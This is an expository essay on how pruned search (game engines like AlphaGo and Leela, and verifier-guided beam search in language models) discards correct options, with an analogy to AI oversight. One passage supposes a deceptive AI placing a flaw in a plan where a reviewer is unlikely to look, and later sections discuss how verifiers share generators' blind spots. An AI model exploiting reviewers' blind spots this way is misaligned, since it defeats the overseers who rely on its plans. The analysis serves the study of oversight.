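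Their forward-pruning program estimated the value of all three moves and dropped the one that looked worst. Without alpha-beta, which they left out, a full search to six levels generates 1,092 positions. The pruned search generates 189, and only 765 if it goes to eight levels. They tested both searches on 5,000 trees of each kind at each of five heights, and compared how often each chose correctly for a given number of positions. Pruning generally did better where neighbouring moves were alike, and slightly worse where they were independent. When neighbouring moves are alike, a program that drops the best move usually still has one nearly as good.

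Smith and Nau concluded that forward pruning might work in games where the moves available in a position are usually about equally good and the program can recognise the exceptions. They thought the card game bridge was a good candidate. Each trick changes the score by only one, so with five tricks left, no two ways of playing on can end more than five tricks apart. A full bridge tree could contain about $6 \times 10^{44}$ positions, while their planned method would examine about 1,300 at most. They had not yet tested how well it played.

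Similarity helps ordinary searches too. In games whose outcomes are independent, looking further ahead can make decisions worse, because the search combines a growing number of unreliable estimates. This doesn't usually happen in chess. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, say the most widely accepted explanation is that different parts of a real game's tree resemble each other. Pearl doubted that real games have enough similarity to explain this, and pointed instead to moves that end the game abruptly, which give the search some reliable values.

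### Answers and objections

None of these researchers studied the oversight of AI, so applying their results to it is an inference. Suppose an overseer must choose among several plans. The plans correspond to Max's moves, and the ways each plan could go wrong correspond to Min's replies. If the overseer wrongly discards the best plan, the outcome is worse by the difference between that plan and the next best. Wrongly discarding an objection makes a plan look better than it is. The overseer picks the plan that looks best, and so tends to pick one whose flaw went unnoticed.

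Reviewing more plans makes this worse. Wilson and colleagues calculated how often a program misreads a position with two moves when its evaluation of each has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong. If both moves win, the program misses the win only by misjudging both, which happens with probability $e^2$. If both lose, misjudging either one makes the position look won, which happens with probability $1-(1-e)^2$. With $e$ at 10%, these probabilities are 1% and 19%. The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer with 20 plans that each have one fatal flaw. If the reviewer has a 10% chance of skipping the objection that would expose each flaw, the chance that at least one bad plan passes is 88%.

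That figure assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent, which they may not be. Wilson and colleagues note that a program that misjudges one position will often misjudge the positions that follow from it. A reviewer may similarly skip the same kind of objection every time. Fewer bad plans might then get through on a typical day, but every plan with that flaw would pass, and a second look by the same reviewer wouldn't catch it.

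This suggests that an overseer who is short of time should cut plans before cutting objections. With time for 100 checks, the overseer could test 20 plans against five objections each, or five plans against 20 objections each. If the plans are of similar quality, testing fewer of them more thoroughly is safer. The overseer may not even need to discard many plans unread, because checking can stop at the first sound objection to a plan, which leaves more checks for the others.

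The theorem also covers what happens after an objection. A plan may include a fix for the problem, such as switching to a backup system. This counts as one of the overseer's moves because the overseer can choose to use it. A reviewer who overlooks the backup will underrate the plan, while one who assumes it will work, without asking what could go wrong, may overrate it. So when time runs out, ignoring possible fixes is the safer mistake, although it will sometimes lead the reviewer to reject a good plan.

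Minimax assumes an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply, but accidents happen by chance. If an objection describes something very unlikely, skipping it does less harm on average than the small tree suggests, though the harm is just as great if the event occurs. The assumption fits better when an AI proposes the plan and has a reason to hide a flaw. The simulations may even understate the danger in that case, because they dropped replies at random, while a deceptive AI could place the flaw where it expects the reviewer not to look.

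### When only one answer is right

The argument for pruning one's own options more freely does not hold when the second-best option is much worse than the best. Lim and Lee's proof covers only the rank of the chosen move, not how much worse it might be. Suppose the two replies under option A are worth 60 and 50 instead of 6 and 5. If the search drops A, it still chooses the second-best option, but that option is now 46 points worse than A instead of one point worse. When a question has only one right answer, as many do, the second-best answer may be worth nothing.

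The risk of losing every good option therefore depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose an overseer wrongly discards each good answer with an independent probability of 10%. If there is only one good answer, the overseer loses it one time in ten, but if there are three, it loses all of them only one time in a thousand. Lim and Lee make a similar point about games when they advise a winning player to prune more on their own moves. A winning player generally has several good moves and can miss some of them without much harm.

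In their model, errors become less frequent further up the tree when wins are common, and more frequent when wins are rare. Suppose each position has two moves and the search misreads 10% of the won positions at the bottom as lost. If nearly every position is a win for Max, both of Max's moves usually win, so the search misses the win only if it rejects both. It rejects a winning move when it misreads either of the two positions that Min can reach, which happens 19% of the time. It therefore rejects both moves 3.6% of the time, and two levels further up the error rate is 0.5%. If wins are so rare that only one of Max's moves works, the search misses the win whenever it rejects that move. The error rate is then 19% after two levels and 34% after four.

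Plaskett's puzzle belongs to the second case, since White's winning line starts with one particular move. It also fails both of Smith and Nau's conditions for safe pruning, because the winning move was far better than its neighbours and Leela's network did not identify it as an exception. The same can happen when an overseer looks for a correct answer among many wrong ones. Discarding some good answers does little harm when independent attempts have reached several by different routes. But if only one answer is right and it looks odd, rejecting it may need as much care as accepting a plan. The risk of discarding the right answer compounds when a reasoning model has to find the one viable step several times in a row.

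## Pruning by learned expectations in Go and chess engines

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, uses a neural network trained on games to predict likely moves. It searches those moves first and has no list of pruning rules. Its successor AlphaZero and the chess program Leela Chess Zero work in much the same way. None of these programs deletes a legal move, but the search may end before it reaches a move to which the network gave a very low probability.

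### How the network steers the search

Go needs some guidance of this kind, because a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150. Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe how AlphaGo handles this. A policy network gives every legal move a prior, the probability that it is the move to play. A value network estimates who will win from a given position. The search then makes many visits to the current position, each time following one line of play down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. At every step on the way down, it picks the move with the highest score. In the form that AlphaZero uses, the score is

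$$Q + cP\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move so far. $P$ is the move's prior, $N$ is the number of visits to the current position, $n$ is the number of those visits that continued with this move, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. In the version Maharaj and colleagues give, $c$ grows slowly as the search continues. After each visit, the program adds the new evaluation to the averages along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

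The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or that the search has rarely tried. For a move with a tiny prior, the bonus grows very slowly. Suppose $c$ is 2 and the program provisionally rates an untried move 0.1 below the favourite. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so this gap equals five percentage points in the chance of winning. If we ignore the favourite's own bonus, the search first tries the move when $2P\sqrt{N}$ exceeds 0.1. The last column includes the favourite's bonus, assuming that the favourite holds the rest of the prior and has received every visit so far.

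| Prior of the untried move | Visits before the first look, ignoring the favourite's bonus | Visits before the first look, including it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | about 160 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | about 4,300 |
| 0.0001 | 250,000 | about 270,000 |

In the simpler calculation, a prior 100 times smaller makes the wait 10,000 times longer. A search that stops after 100,000 visits has pruned the last move in the table, even though the move is still on its list. If a reviewer with time for 100 checks allocated them by this formula, an objection with a prior below 1 in 200 would never be checked.

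A single visit is also seldom enough to judge a move. Suppose a move with a prior of 0.01 gives up a piece, and the first visit leaves it 0.5 behind the favourite. Its bonus is now half what it was, so the second visit comes after 2,500 total visits at the earliest. After a million, the search will have tried the move about 40 times. If the sacrifice works only because of another surprising move further on, the search has to find that later move within those 40 visits, and the table suggests that 40 may be too few to try it even once. Because $Q$ is an average, the first good result also raises it only a little.

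With unlimited visits, the search would correct any prior, and Silver and colleagues note that this kind of search converges on optimal play. In practice, the result depends on how wrong the priors are and how many visits the program can make. AlphaGo's policy network predicted human experts' moves 57% of the time, far better than earlier networks, but the search still had a good deal to correct.

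A stronger network can also make a search worse. Silver and colleagues trained a second policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and it won more than 80% of its games against the network trained on human moves. Yet AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network supplied the priors. The researchers presume this is because "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while the second network concentrated on the single best one. This concentration helps a player who has to move immediately, but in a search it means the alternatives are explored too little to reveal when the first choice is wrong.

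### AlphaGo's moves 37 and 78

The standard examples of surprising play are two moves from the 2016 match, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives each move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Google said in 2016 that this was the chance of a human playing the move, so the figure probably came from the network trained on human games, which also supplied the priors for the search.

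AlphaGo's search overcame a low prior to choose Move 37, which helped it win the game. Under the formula, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.0001 after about 10,000 visits, even if the program provisionally rates that move as highly as the favourite. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so by the end of the search Move 37 must have had more visits than every move a human was more likely to choose.

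Move 78 had the opposite result, and AlphaGo lost the game. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, and that commentators considered Lee's move 78 brilliant and AlphaGo's move 79 a mistake. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reported on the day that Demis Hassabis, who headed the AlphaGo team, also placed the mistake at move 79. In two posts reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human Outsmarts AI*, Hassabis wrote that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chances was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87.

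The idea that pruning caused the loss came from outside DeepMind. David Ormerod of the website Go Game Guru suggested, before any analysis of the moves was available, that the search had dropped an important line because it seemed irrelevant. Players on the forum Life In 19x19 proposed a more detailed version. AlphaGo may reuse its analysis from earlier turns, and one player, posting as Uberdude, reasoned that it would have visited such an unlikely move very little, so it would have had almost no stored analysis when Lee played it. Another player replied that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79, and that thinking longer probably wouldn't have helped, since its evaluation stayed high for another eight moves. Solomon, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, argued that AlphaGo had a stronger answer on the point next to the one it chose.

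Pruning is a plausible explanation for how AlphaGo got into this position. Move 78 was an opponent's reply, and a search that overlooks a reply tends to overrate the moves that allow it. Pruning explains move 79 less well. Lee's stone was already on the board, so the low prior on move 78 no longer mattered, yet AlphaGo still chose badly. The search may have neglected a later move in the line, or the value network may have misjudged the positions it reached. Hassabis's posts fit both explanations because they include the value network's output but not the lines the search followed.

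DeepMind apparently fixed the problem. According to a secondhand report in wineandgolover's *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, team member Aja Huang told an audience at Leiden University that AlphaGo now found the correct response. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that a later program, KataGo, keeps a comfortable lead after move 78. Neither report shows whether the improvement came from better priors, better evaluation or more search.

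Hsu (2020) summarises an account by David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, in which the program had "holes" that showed up in roughly one game in five. Silver had correctly predicted that AlphaGo might lose one game to Lee this way, and DeepMind developed AlphaZero partly to remove the holes. At a rate of one game in five, a five-game match has about a two in three chance of revealing at least one hole. A fault that appeared in one game in 5,000 would be just as serious when it appeared, but a short match would almost certainly not reveal it.

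### Lines that Leela did not follow

Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, the chess problem described at the start. They first used the version Plaskett had shown, which has a flaw that lets Black escape the checkmate, though White still wins. At a nominal depth of 30 half-moves, which took 77 seconds, the winning move was not among Stockfish's top five, and all five left White losing. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, Stockfish ranked the winning move first and gave White a 91% chance of winning. On the corrected puzzle, it found the forced mate at depth 37, after 24 minutes. The researchers suspect that late move reductions delayed Stockfish in finding the key sacrifice.

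Leela missed the mate until the researchers supplied the first move. It had given that move a prior of 7.4%, compared with 15.8% for the capture that took up most of its search. Under the formula, a move with that prior gets its first visit almost immediately, so the low prior can't fully explain the miss. A better clue is that Leela's own analysis of the winning first move follows the solution for White's first two moves, then promotes a pawn where the solution sacrifices a knight. Maharaj and colleagues point out that Leela has to find the entire mate before it can register the benefit of the sacrifice. Until then, every visit to the sacrifice lowers the evaluation of the whole line, which sends later visits elsewhere.

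Supplying the first move broke this cycle because all of Leela's visits then went to the winning line. From the same starting point, Stockfish searched around 500 million positions to find the mate, roughly 90 times as many as Leela. Learned guidance can therefore be far more efficient than a broad search once it is applied in the right part of the tree.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, report a plainer failure in a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a rook move. Leela's network gave this move a prior of 16.5%, the second highest, and rated the resulting position almost as good for White as the one after its first choice. But Leela had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say a conventional alpha-beta search would typically find it almost instantly. Again, the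 search must have gone wrong somewhere after the first move.

Most poor priors do much less harm. In another of their examples, White can sacrifice the queen and give checkmate on the next move. Leela's network gave the sacrifice a prior of 16% and a knight move 61%, but the search switched to the sacrifice after 11 positions and found the mate after 15. In a position from one of AlphaZero's published analyses, its network ranked the best move fourth, with a prior of 10%, and the search preferred it after 64 positions. In both cases, a short search showed that the move was good.

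Looking briefly at a move doesn't help if the evaluation is worthless too. Zhou and Riis showed this with Nim, a game in which players take turns removing counters from heaps and whoever takes the last one wins. The winning strategy depends on whether certain counts are odd or even, so if one small part of the board is hidden, the rest gives no hint of who is winning. Neural networks struggle to learn such rules. On larger boards, the policy network in their AlphaZero-style program picked moves no better than chance, and the value network did no better at telling won positions from lost ones. The search therefore had no useful guidance on which moves to examine or how to judge the positions it reached.

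The researchers use these results to distinguish "champions" from "experts". A champion wins from the normal starting position, often by steering the game towards positions it handles well. An expert finds the best move in any legal position. Self-play training rewards champions, and an opponent can sometimes beat one by forcing it into unfamiliar positions, as adversarial attacks on Go programs have done. Similarly, an AI reviewer with an excellent record on ordinary plans has shown only that it is a champion, and judging an unusual plan may require an expert.

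### Solutions that the network found and then overrode

A network can identify a good move partway through its computation and still give it a low prior. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found many such cases in Leela in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). Leela's network passes each position through 15 layers before it outputs its priors. The researchers used a method called the logit lens to read off the move that the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In many chess puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move and the final output replaced it with another. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

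The complete network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles without search. In that set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The researchers then collected a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using filters meant to select positions where look-ahead matters. Of these, 87.3% involved a sacrifice. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

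To find out whether the network had worked out these solutions, the researchers repeated tests that others had used to show that Leela looks ahead. Disturbing the information stored for squares where later moves of the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the right move's probability. A simple decoder could also predict the player's next move in the solution from the network's internal activity, with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, and only the final processing step displaced it. Leela's value output, calculated from the same layers, was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of cases.

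The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. To test whether this caution caused the overrides, the researchers used ordinary positions to calculate a change in the network's internal activity that would reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, and applied it just before the last layer. The best setting raised the solve rate on the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It also recovered 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the setting. Random changes helped far less, which is good evidence that learned caution causes many of the overrides.

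Leela would not necessarily play better without this caution, because puzzles are unusual positions in which the winning move is often a sacrifice, while most sacrifices in ordinary games lose material. The final layer makes the network reject some correct answers it had already found, but it also makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament without search, the complete network was rated about 600 Elo above a version that stopped one layer earlier, which corresponds to scoring roughly 97% against it.

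Search removes most of these errors. The researchers ran Leela with its normal priors and with priors taken from the second-to-last layer, and counted how often it played the first move of the solution:

| Puzzles | Source of the priors | 1 position | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
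| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The final layer's scores of 0% and 100% in the first column follow from how the researchers chose the puzzles, so the later columns are more informative. On forgotten puzzles, the final layer's caution means that the search needs more positions to reach the same success rate. On solved puzzles, the final layer gives a large advantage without search, but searching eight positions removes most of it. These overrides are mild compared with a prior of 0.0001. The median prior for the correct move was 0.159, low enough that another move ranked first but high enough that the search examined the correct move early. Even so, with its normal priors Leela failed to solve 71 of the forgotten puzzles at any of these budgets.

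A system that outputs its first answer without searching has no such correction. Sandmann and colleagues argue that training might not fix the problem in language models that reason step by step. A common training method samples several complete chains of reasoning and rewards those that reach the right answer. If the model's expectations make the right chain very unlikely, it may never appear in the sample, leaving nothing to reward. The researchers leave open whether similar overrides affect mathematical reasoning.

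The result for the value output suggests a check that takes little compute. A system could search further when its evaluation of the outcomes disagrees with its initial choice. This check would have flagged 97% of the forgotten puzzles, but its usefulness would also depend on how often it raised false alarms when the initial choice was right.

### Giving unlikely moves a chance

The most common safeguard is random noise, which a program adds to the priors at the top of the tree during training games. The self-play settings that Sandmann and colleagues list for Leela replace each prior $P$ with $0.9P + 0.1\eta$, where $\eta$ is a random share and the shares of all the moves add up to 1. A few moves receive most of the noise. With 30 legal moves, the noise adds at least 0.01 to a particular move's prior in about one search in ten, which is enough to get a move with a very low prior searched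 early. In about half of all searches, it adds less than 0.0001. Noise therefore can't guarantee that a particular search will try a given move, but over millions of training games it gives almost every kind of move a trial. If a move does well, the network learns to give it a higher prior. However, the noise also sends many visits to moves that aren't worth searching.

Leela's training search also treats every untried move at the top of the tree as a certain win until it has been examined, so in practice each one gets at least one visit. With 30 legal moves, this takes about 30 visits out of a typical 860. The training search gave the correct move the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, while the normal playing settings found it in 97.8% at 800 positions. The training search missed about a quarter as many, but the two searches also differ in several other settings and in their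 stopping rules, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one difference. In most of the 49 puzzles the training search still missed, the value output rated the position after the solution as lost, so the guaranteed visit didn't help.

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, addresses this with forced playouts. In training games, once a move at the top of the tree has received a visit, the program guarantees it at least $\sqrt{2PN}$ visits. A move with a prior of 0.01 gets at least two visits by the time the search reaches 200, and four by 800, however bad the first result was. In the earlier example, the ordinary formula delayed the second visit until at least 2,500. But a move with a prior of 0.0001 is guaranteed nothing at 800 visits, so forced playouts work best after noise has raised the prior. Forced visits still use computation, but KataGo removes those that the move's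 results did not justify before the network learns from the search. Otherwise the network would learn to expect bad moves because the program was forced to examine them.

With noise alone, training may take a very long time to find a solution that depends on several unlikely moves in a row. When people know of such a blind spot, they can start some training games from the position where it occurs, as KataGo's training has done. These games teach the network about the known case and perhaps about similar ones. But they take the place of games from ordinary positions, and they can't help with a blind spot that nobody has noticed.

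Gradual widening, also known as progressive widening, comes from earlier Go programs. The search starts with only the most promising moves and adds more as visits accumulate. If it considers the top $\sqrt{N}$ moves after $N$ visits, the move ranked 30th enters after 900 visits, whether its prior is 0.01 or 0.0001, and the last of 250 moves enters after 62,500. A move's rank alone determines when it enters, however small its prior. The drawback is that the search spends some of its time on every poor move ranked higher. The growing bonus in AlphaZero's formula has much the same effect without a separate list, but it doesn't fix the number of visits by which a move of a given rank must be considered.

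For actual play, Leela's default settings drop the noise and the guaranteed first look but keep a milder safeguard. They flatten the priors by raising each one to the power 1/1.359 and rescaling them to add up to 1, so a prior of 0.0001 becomes roughly 0.001. With $c$ at 2 and the same shortfall of 0.1, Leela would first try that move after a few thousand visits instead of 250,000. Another setting partly offsets this by lowering the estimated value of untried moves by up to 0.33, and a shortfall of 0.33 makes the wait about 11 times longer than a shortfall of 0.1.

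Root noise, forced playouts and Leela's guaranteed first look all apply only to the first move of a search. They can indirectly improve play deeper in the tree, because each position reached in a training game becomes the top of its own search. But they would not have made AlphaGo examine Lee's move 78 before Lee played it, or made Leela spend longer on the knight sacrifice two moves into Plaskett's puzzle. Similarly, an overseer who occasionally examines a random unlikely plan can still miss an important objection to it if each objection gets attention only in proportion to how likely it seems.

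## Language-model search guided by a scoring model

AlphaGo and Leela may return to a neglected move if they search for longer. Beam search, the standard way to search a language model's reasoning with a verifier, permanently deletes low-scoring partial solutions. If it deletes every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, continuing from the remaining ones won't find that answer.

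### Deleting partial solutions

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a simple version of beam search for mathematics problems:

1. The language model writes $K$ possible first steps.
2. The verifier scores each of them.
3. The search keeps the $b$ candidates with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
4. The language model writes $K/b$ continuations of each survivor, which brings the total back to $K$.
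5. The search repeats the scoring, deleting and continuing until the surviving solutions are complete.

With $K=64$ and $b=8$, the search deletes 56 of the 64 candidates at each step. Solutions in these experiments could run to 30 steps, and to reach a correct one, the search had to keep at least one viable branch among the eight at every step.

The verifier is usually one of two kinds. An outcome value model (OVM) estimates the probability that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on 50 to 100 complete solutions to each problem, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. A PRM judges whether the steps themselves are correct, so it needs a label for every step. People can supply these labels, but that is expensive. Math-Shepherd, the dataset that Yu and colleagues used for their PRMs, instead labels a step automatically, according to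 how many of its sampled continuations reach the known answer. (In a related method called Tree of Thoughts, the language model scores its own partial solutions.)

### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, which finishes every solution it starts. They used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and built the verifiers from the same models. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

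When each method produced a single solution, guided search did better. On GSM8K, search with a PRM led by more than 20 percentage points, but it had fallen behind repeated sampling by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with an OVM at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage, for DeepSeekMath 7B. For the "unfamiliar" rows, the researchers left all problems of that level out of the training data.

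| Problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

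The losses generally grow with difficulty, although people most want guided search for hard problems. The comparison also favours guided search, because it matches the methods on the number of finished solutions and ignores how much text they generated. Beam search wrote eight candidates for every one it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text per finished solution. That extra text may explain some of its lead at one solution, but beam search still lost at 32 solutions.

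To find the cause, the researchers examined failed searches that used an OVM with $K=64$ and $b=8$. They counted a partial solution as viable if any of its sampled continuations (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. False prunes accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems. In the rest, the language model had written no viable candidate at some step.

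The viability test can be wrong in both directions. A branch that succeeds 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 trials, and the researchers would then miss a false prune. A continuation can also reach the right number through bad reasoning, which makes a flawed branch look viable. The second kind of error would have to far outnumber the first for generation to be the main problem. The researchers did not repeat the count for PRMs.

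With $b$ fixed at 8, raising the number of candidates $K$ left coverage flat or reduced it. The researchers also looked at the first cut alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a viable one among them, but the verifier was barely better at keeping one, and sometimes worse. Most false prunes happened at steps where few of the candidates were viable, which fits the earlier result for games with few winning moves.

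### When someone has to pick the answer

Coverage is the right measure when an exact test, such as a formal proof checker, can pick out the correct solution. Without such a test, someone still has to find the correct solution among the wrong ones, which removes much of the advantage of repeated sampling.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and its companion process reward model (PRM) on 23 sets of mathematics problems, measuring the accuracy of the final choice. Best-of-N, in which the model wrote eight complete solutions and the PRM picked one, averaged 72.7%. Beam search averaged 71.9%, which is not a statistically significant difference, and generated considerably more text. A majority vote among eight solutions, without the PRM, averaged 71.4%.

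At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the PRM passed over a correct answer on about 7% of them. These are misjudgements, because the PRM scored complete solutions. They are easier to fix than false prunes because the correct solution still exists and a better verifier or a person could find it, whereas beam search may never have finished writing it.

Cinquin and colleagues also found that scores were less reliable earlier in a solution. The correlation between a PRM's score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search therefore uses the least reliable scores to make its earliest cuts, which remove the most possibilities. A search that relied only on the scores of complete solutions had the best average rank among the tree searches they tried.

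The quality of the verifier strongly affects whether beam search beats best-of-N. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, tested five language models with three PRMs on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and averaged the results over budgets of 4 to 256 candidate solutions. Beam search was less accurate than best-of-N for four of the five models with a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, but more accurate for four of the five with either of two newer PRMs. For Llama 3.1 8B, beam search scored 55.4% against 61.0% for best-of-N with the older PRM, and 68.7% against 66.1% with the best of the newer ones. Yu and colleagues suspected that noise and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data had hurt their own PRMs, so their largest losses are probably larger than a good PRM would cause.

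Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest language model in the test, was the exception with both newer PRMs. Its accuracy was 84.1% and 82.1% with beam search, against 84.6% and 84.9% with best-of-N. A model that usually solves the problem unaided has less to gain from pruning. None of these studies of guided search used a generator with more than 8 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues did not vary the size of the verifier. The size of the losses could therefore be quite different for the much stronger models of late 2026.

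### How a good step gets a low score

*TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a hand classification of 57 errors by an existing PRM that checks solutions to mathematics problems with pictures. In 20 cases the PRM had missed a false description of the picture, and in 19 it had given a low score to a valid first step, often one that just restated the problem. The researchers call the second error "first step bias" and think the automatic labels in the training data probably cause it.

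Suppose the labelling program writes 16 continuations of each step, on a problem so hard that even a good first step leads to the right answer only 2% of the time. All 16 continuations will fail about 72% of the time, and the good step will then get the same label as a hopeless one. If the PRM only learned to lower the scores of all first steps on a hard problem by the same amount, beam search would be unaffected, because it compares candidates for the same problem, but a system that discards everything below a fixed score could lose them all. Beam search also suffers if the labels give the PRM little evidence for telling good first steps from bad ones.

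Unusual wording can also cause a search to prune a correct step. Song and colleagues show a correct step that a process reward model (PRM) scored low because its phrasing was unlike the training data. In another case, a PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring step would have discarded the correct one.

Even a verifier with no such biases would make mistakes, because the search looks for the highest score. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this by treating each score as the candidate's true value plus a fixed bias and a random error. Suppose there are $m$ viable candidates and $n$ hopeless ones, and the viable ones are ahead by at most $g$ standard deviations of the random error. If the search keeps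 only the top candidate, the probability that it keeps a hopeless one is at least

$$\Phi(a)^m\left[1-\Phi(a+g)^n\right]$$

for any number $a$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a normally distributed error falls below $a$ standard deviations. The first factor is the probability that none of the viable candidates gets an error above $a$. The second is the probability that at least one hopeless candidate gets an error above $a+g$, which is enough to overtake them all.

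The second factor grows with $n$ because each extra hopeless candidate is another chance for a lucky error. Suppose one viable candidate is truly two standard deviations better than the rest, and the verifier's accuracy stays the same throughout. The viable candidate scores below at least one hopeless candidate about 8% of the time when there is one, 29% when there are seven, and 62% when there are 63. Keeping the top eight of the 64 candidates instead of only the top one reduces the chance of discarding the viable candidate to about 20%.

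This helps explain why Yu and colleagues gained so little from generating more candidates. Extra candidates raise the chance that a viable one exists, but also the chance that a hopeless one outscores it. The risk of losing every viable branch also compounds, so 5% at each step becomes 40% over ten steps.

### Mistakes that verifiers and generators share

The calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a verifier may consistently give low scores to the same kind of correct step. If it was trained on data similar to the generator's, it may also give high scores to the generator's mistakes.

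In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more two models agree on multiple-choice questions, including on the same wrong options, than their accuracy would predict. They then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This is partly because better models both deserve higher marks and resemble good judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

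In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

Using a verifier from another developer may not solve the problem. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. This is a correlation, and they did not test verifiers that score individual steps. But it suggests that a verifier can be more accurate overall and still share more of the generator's remaining errors.

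A strong generator's mistakes can also be harder for any verifier to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 14 open models and GPT-4o each checked complete answers from all 15 models. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong models more often built a consistent argument on an early mistake. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, so similarity between models from the same family can't alone explain it.

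Verifiers were most likely to reject correct answers on hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so they could reject a correct answer because their own solution was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrong rejections involved this kind of mistake. Larger verifiers did not fix this. On the hardest mathematics problems, their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models and Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, also tended to reject correct answers on hard problems. These results are better evidence than the beam-search experiments that the problem persists in stronger models, although they concern complete answers rather than partial ones.

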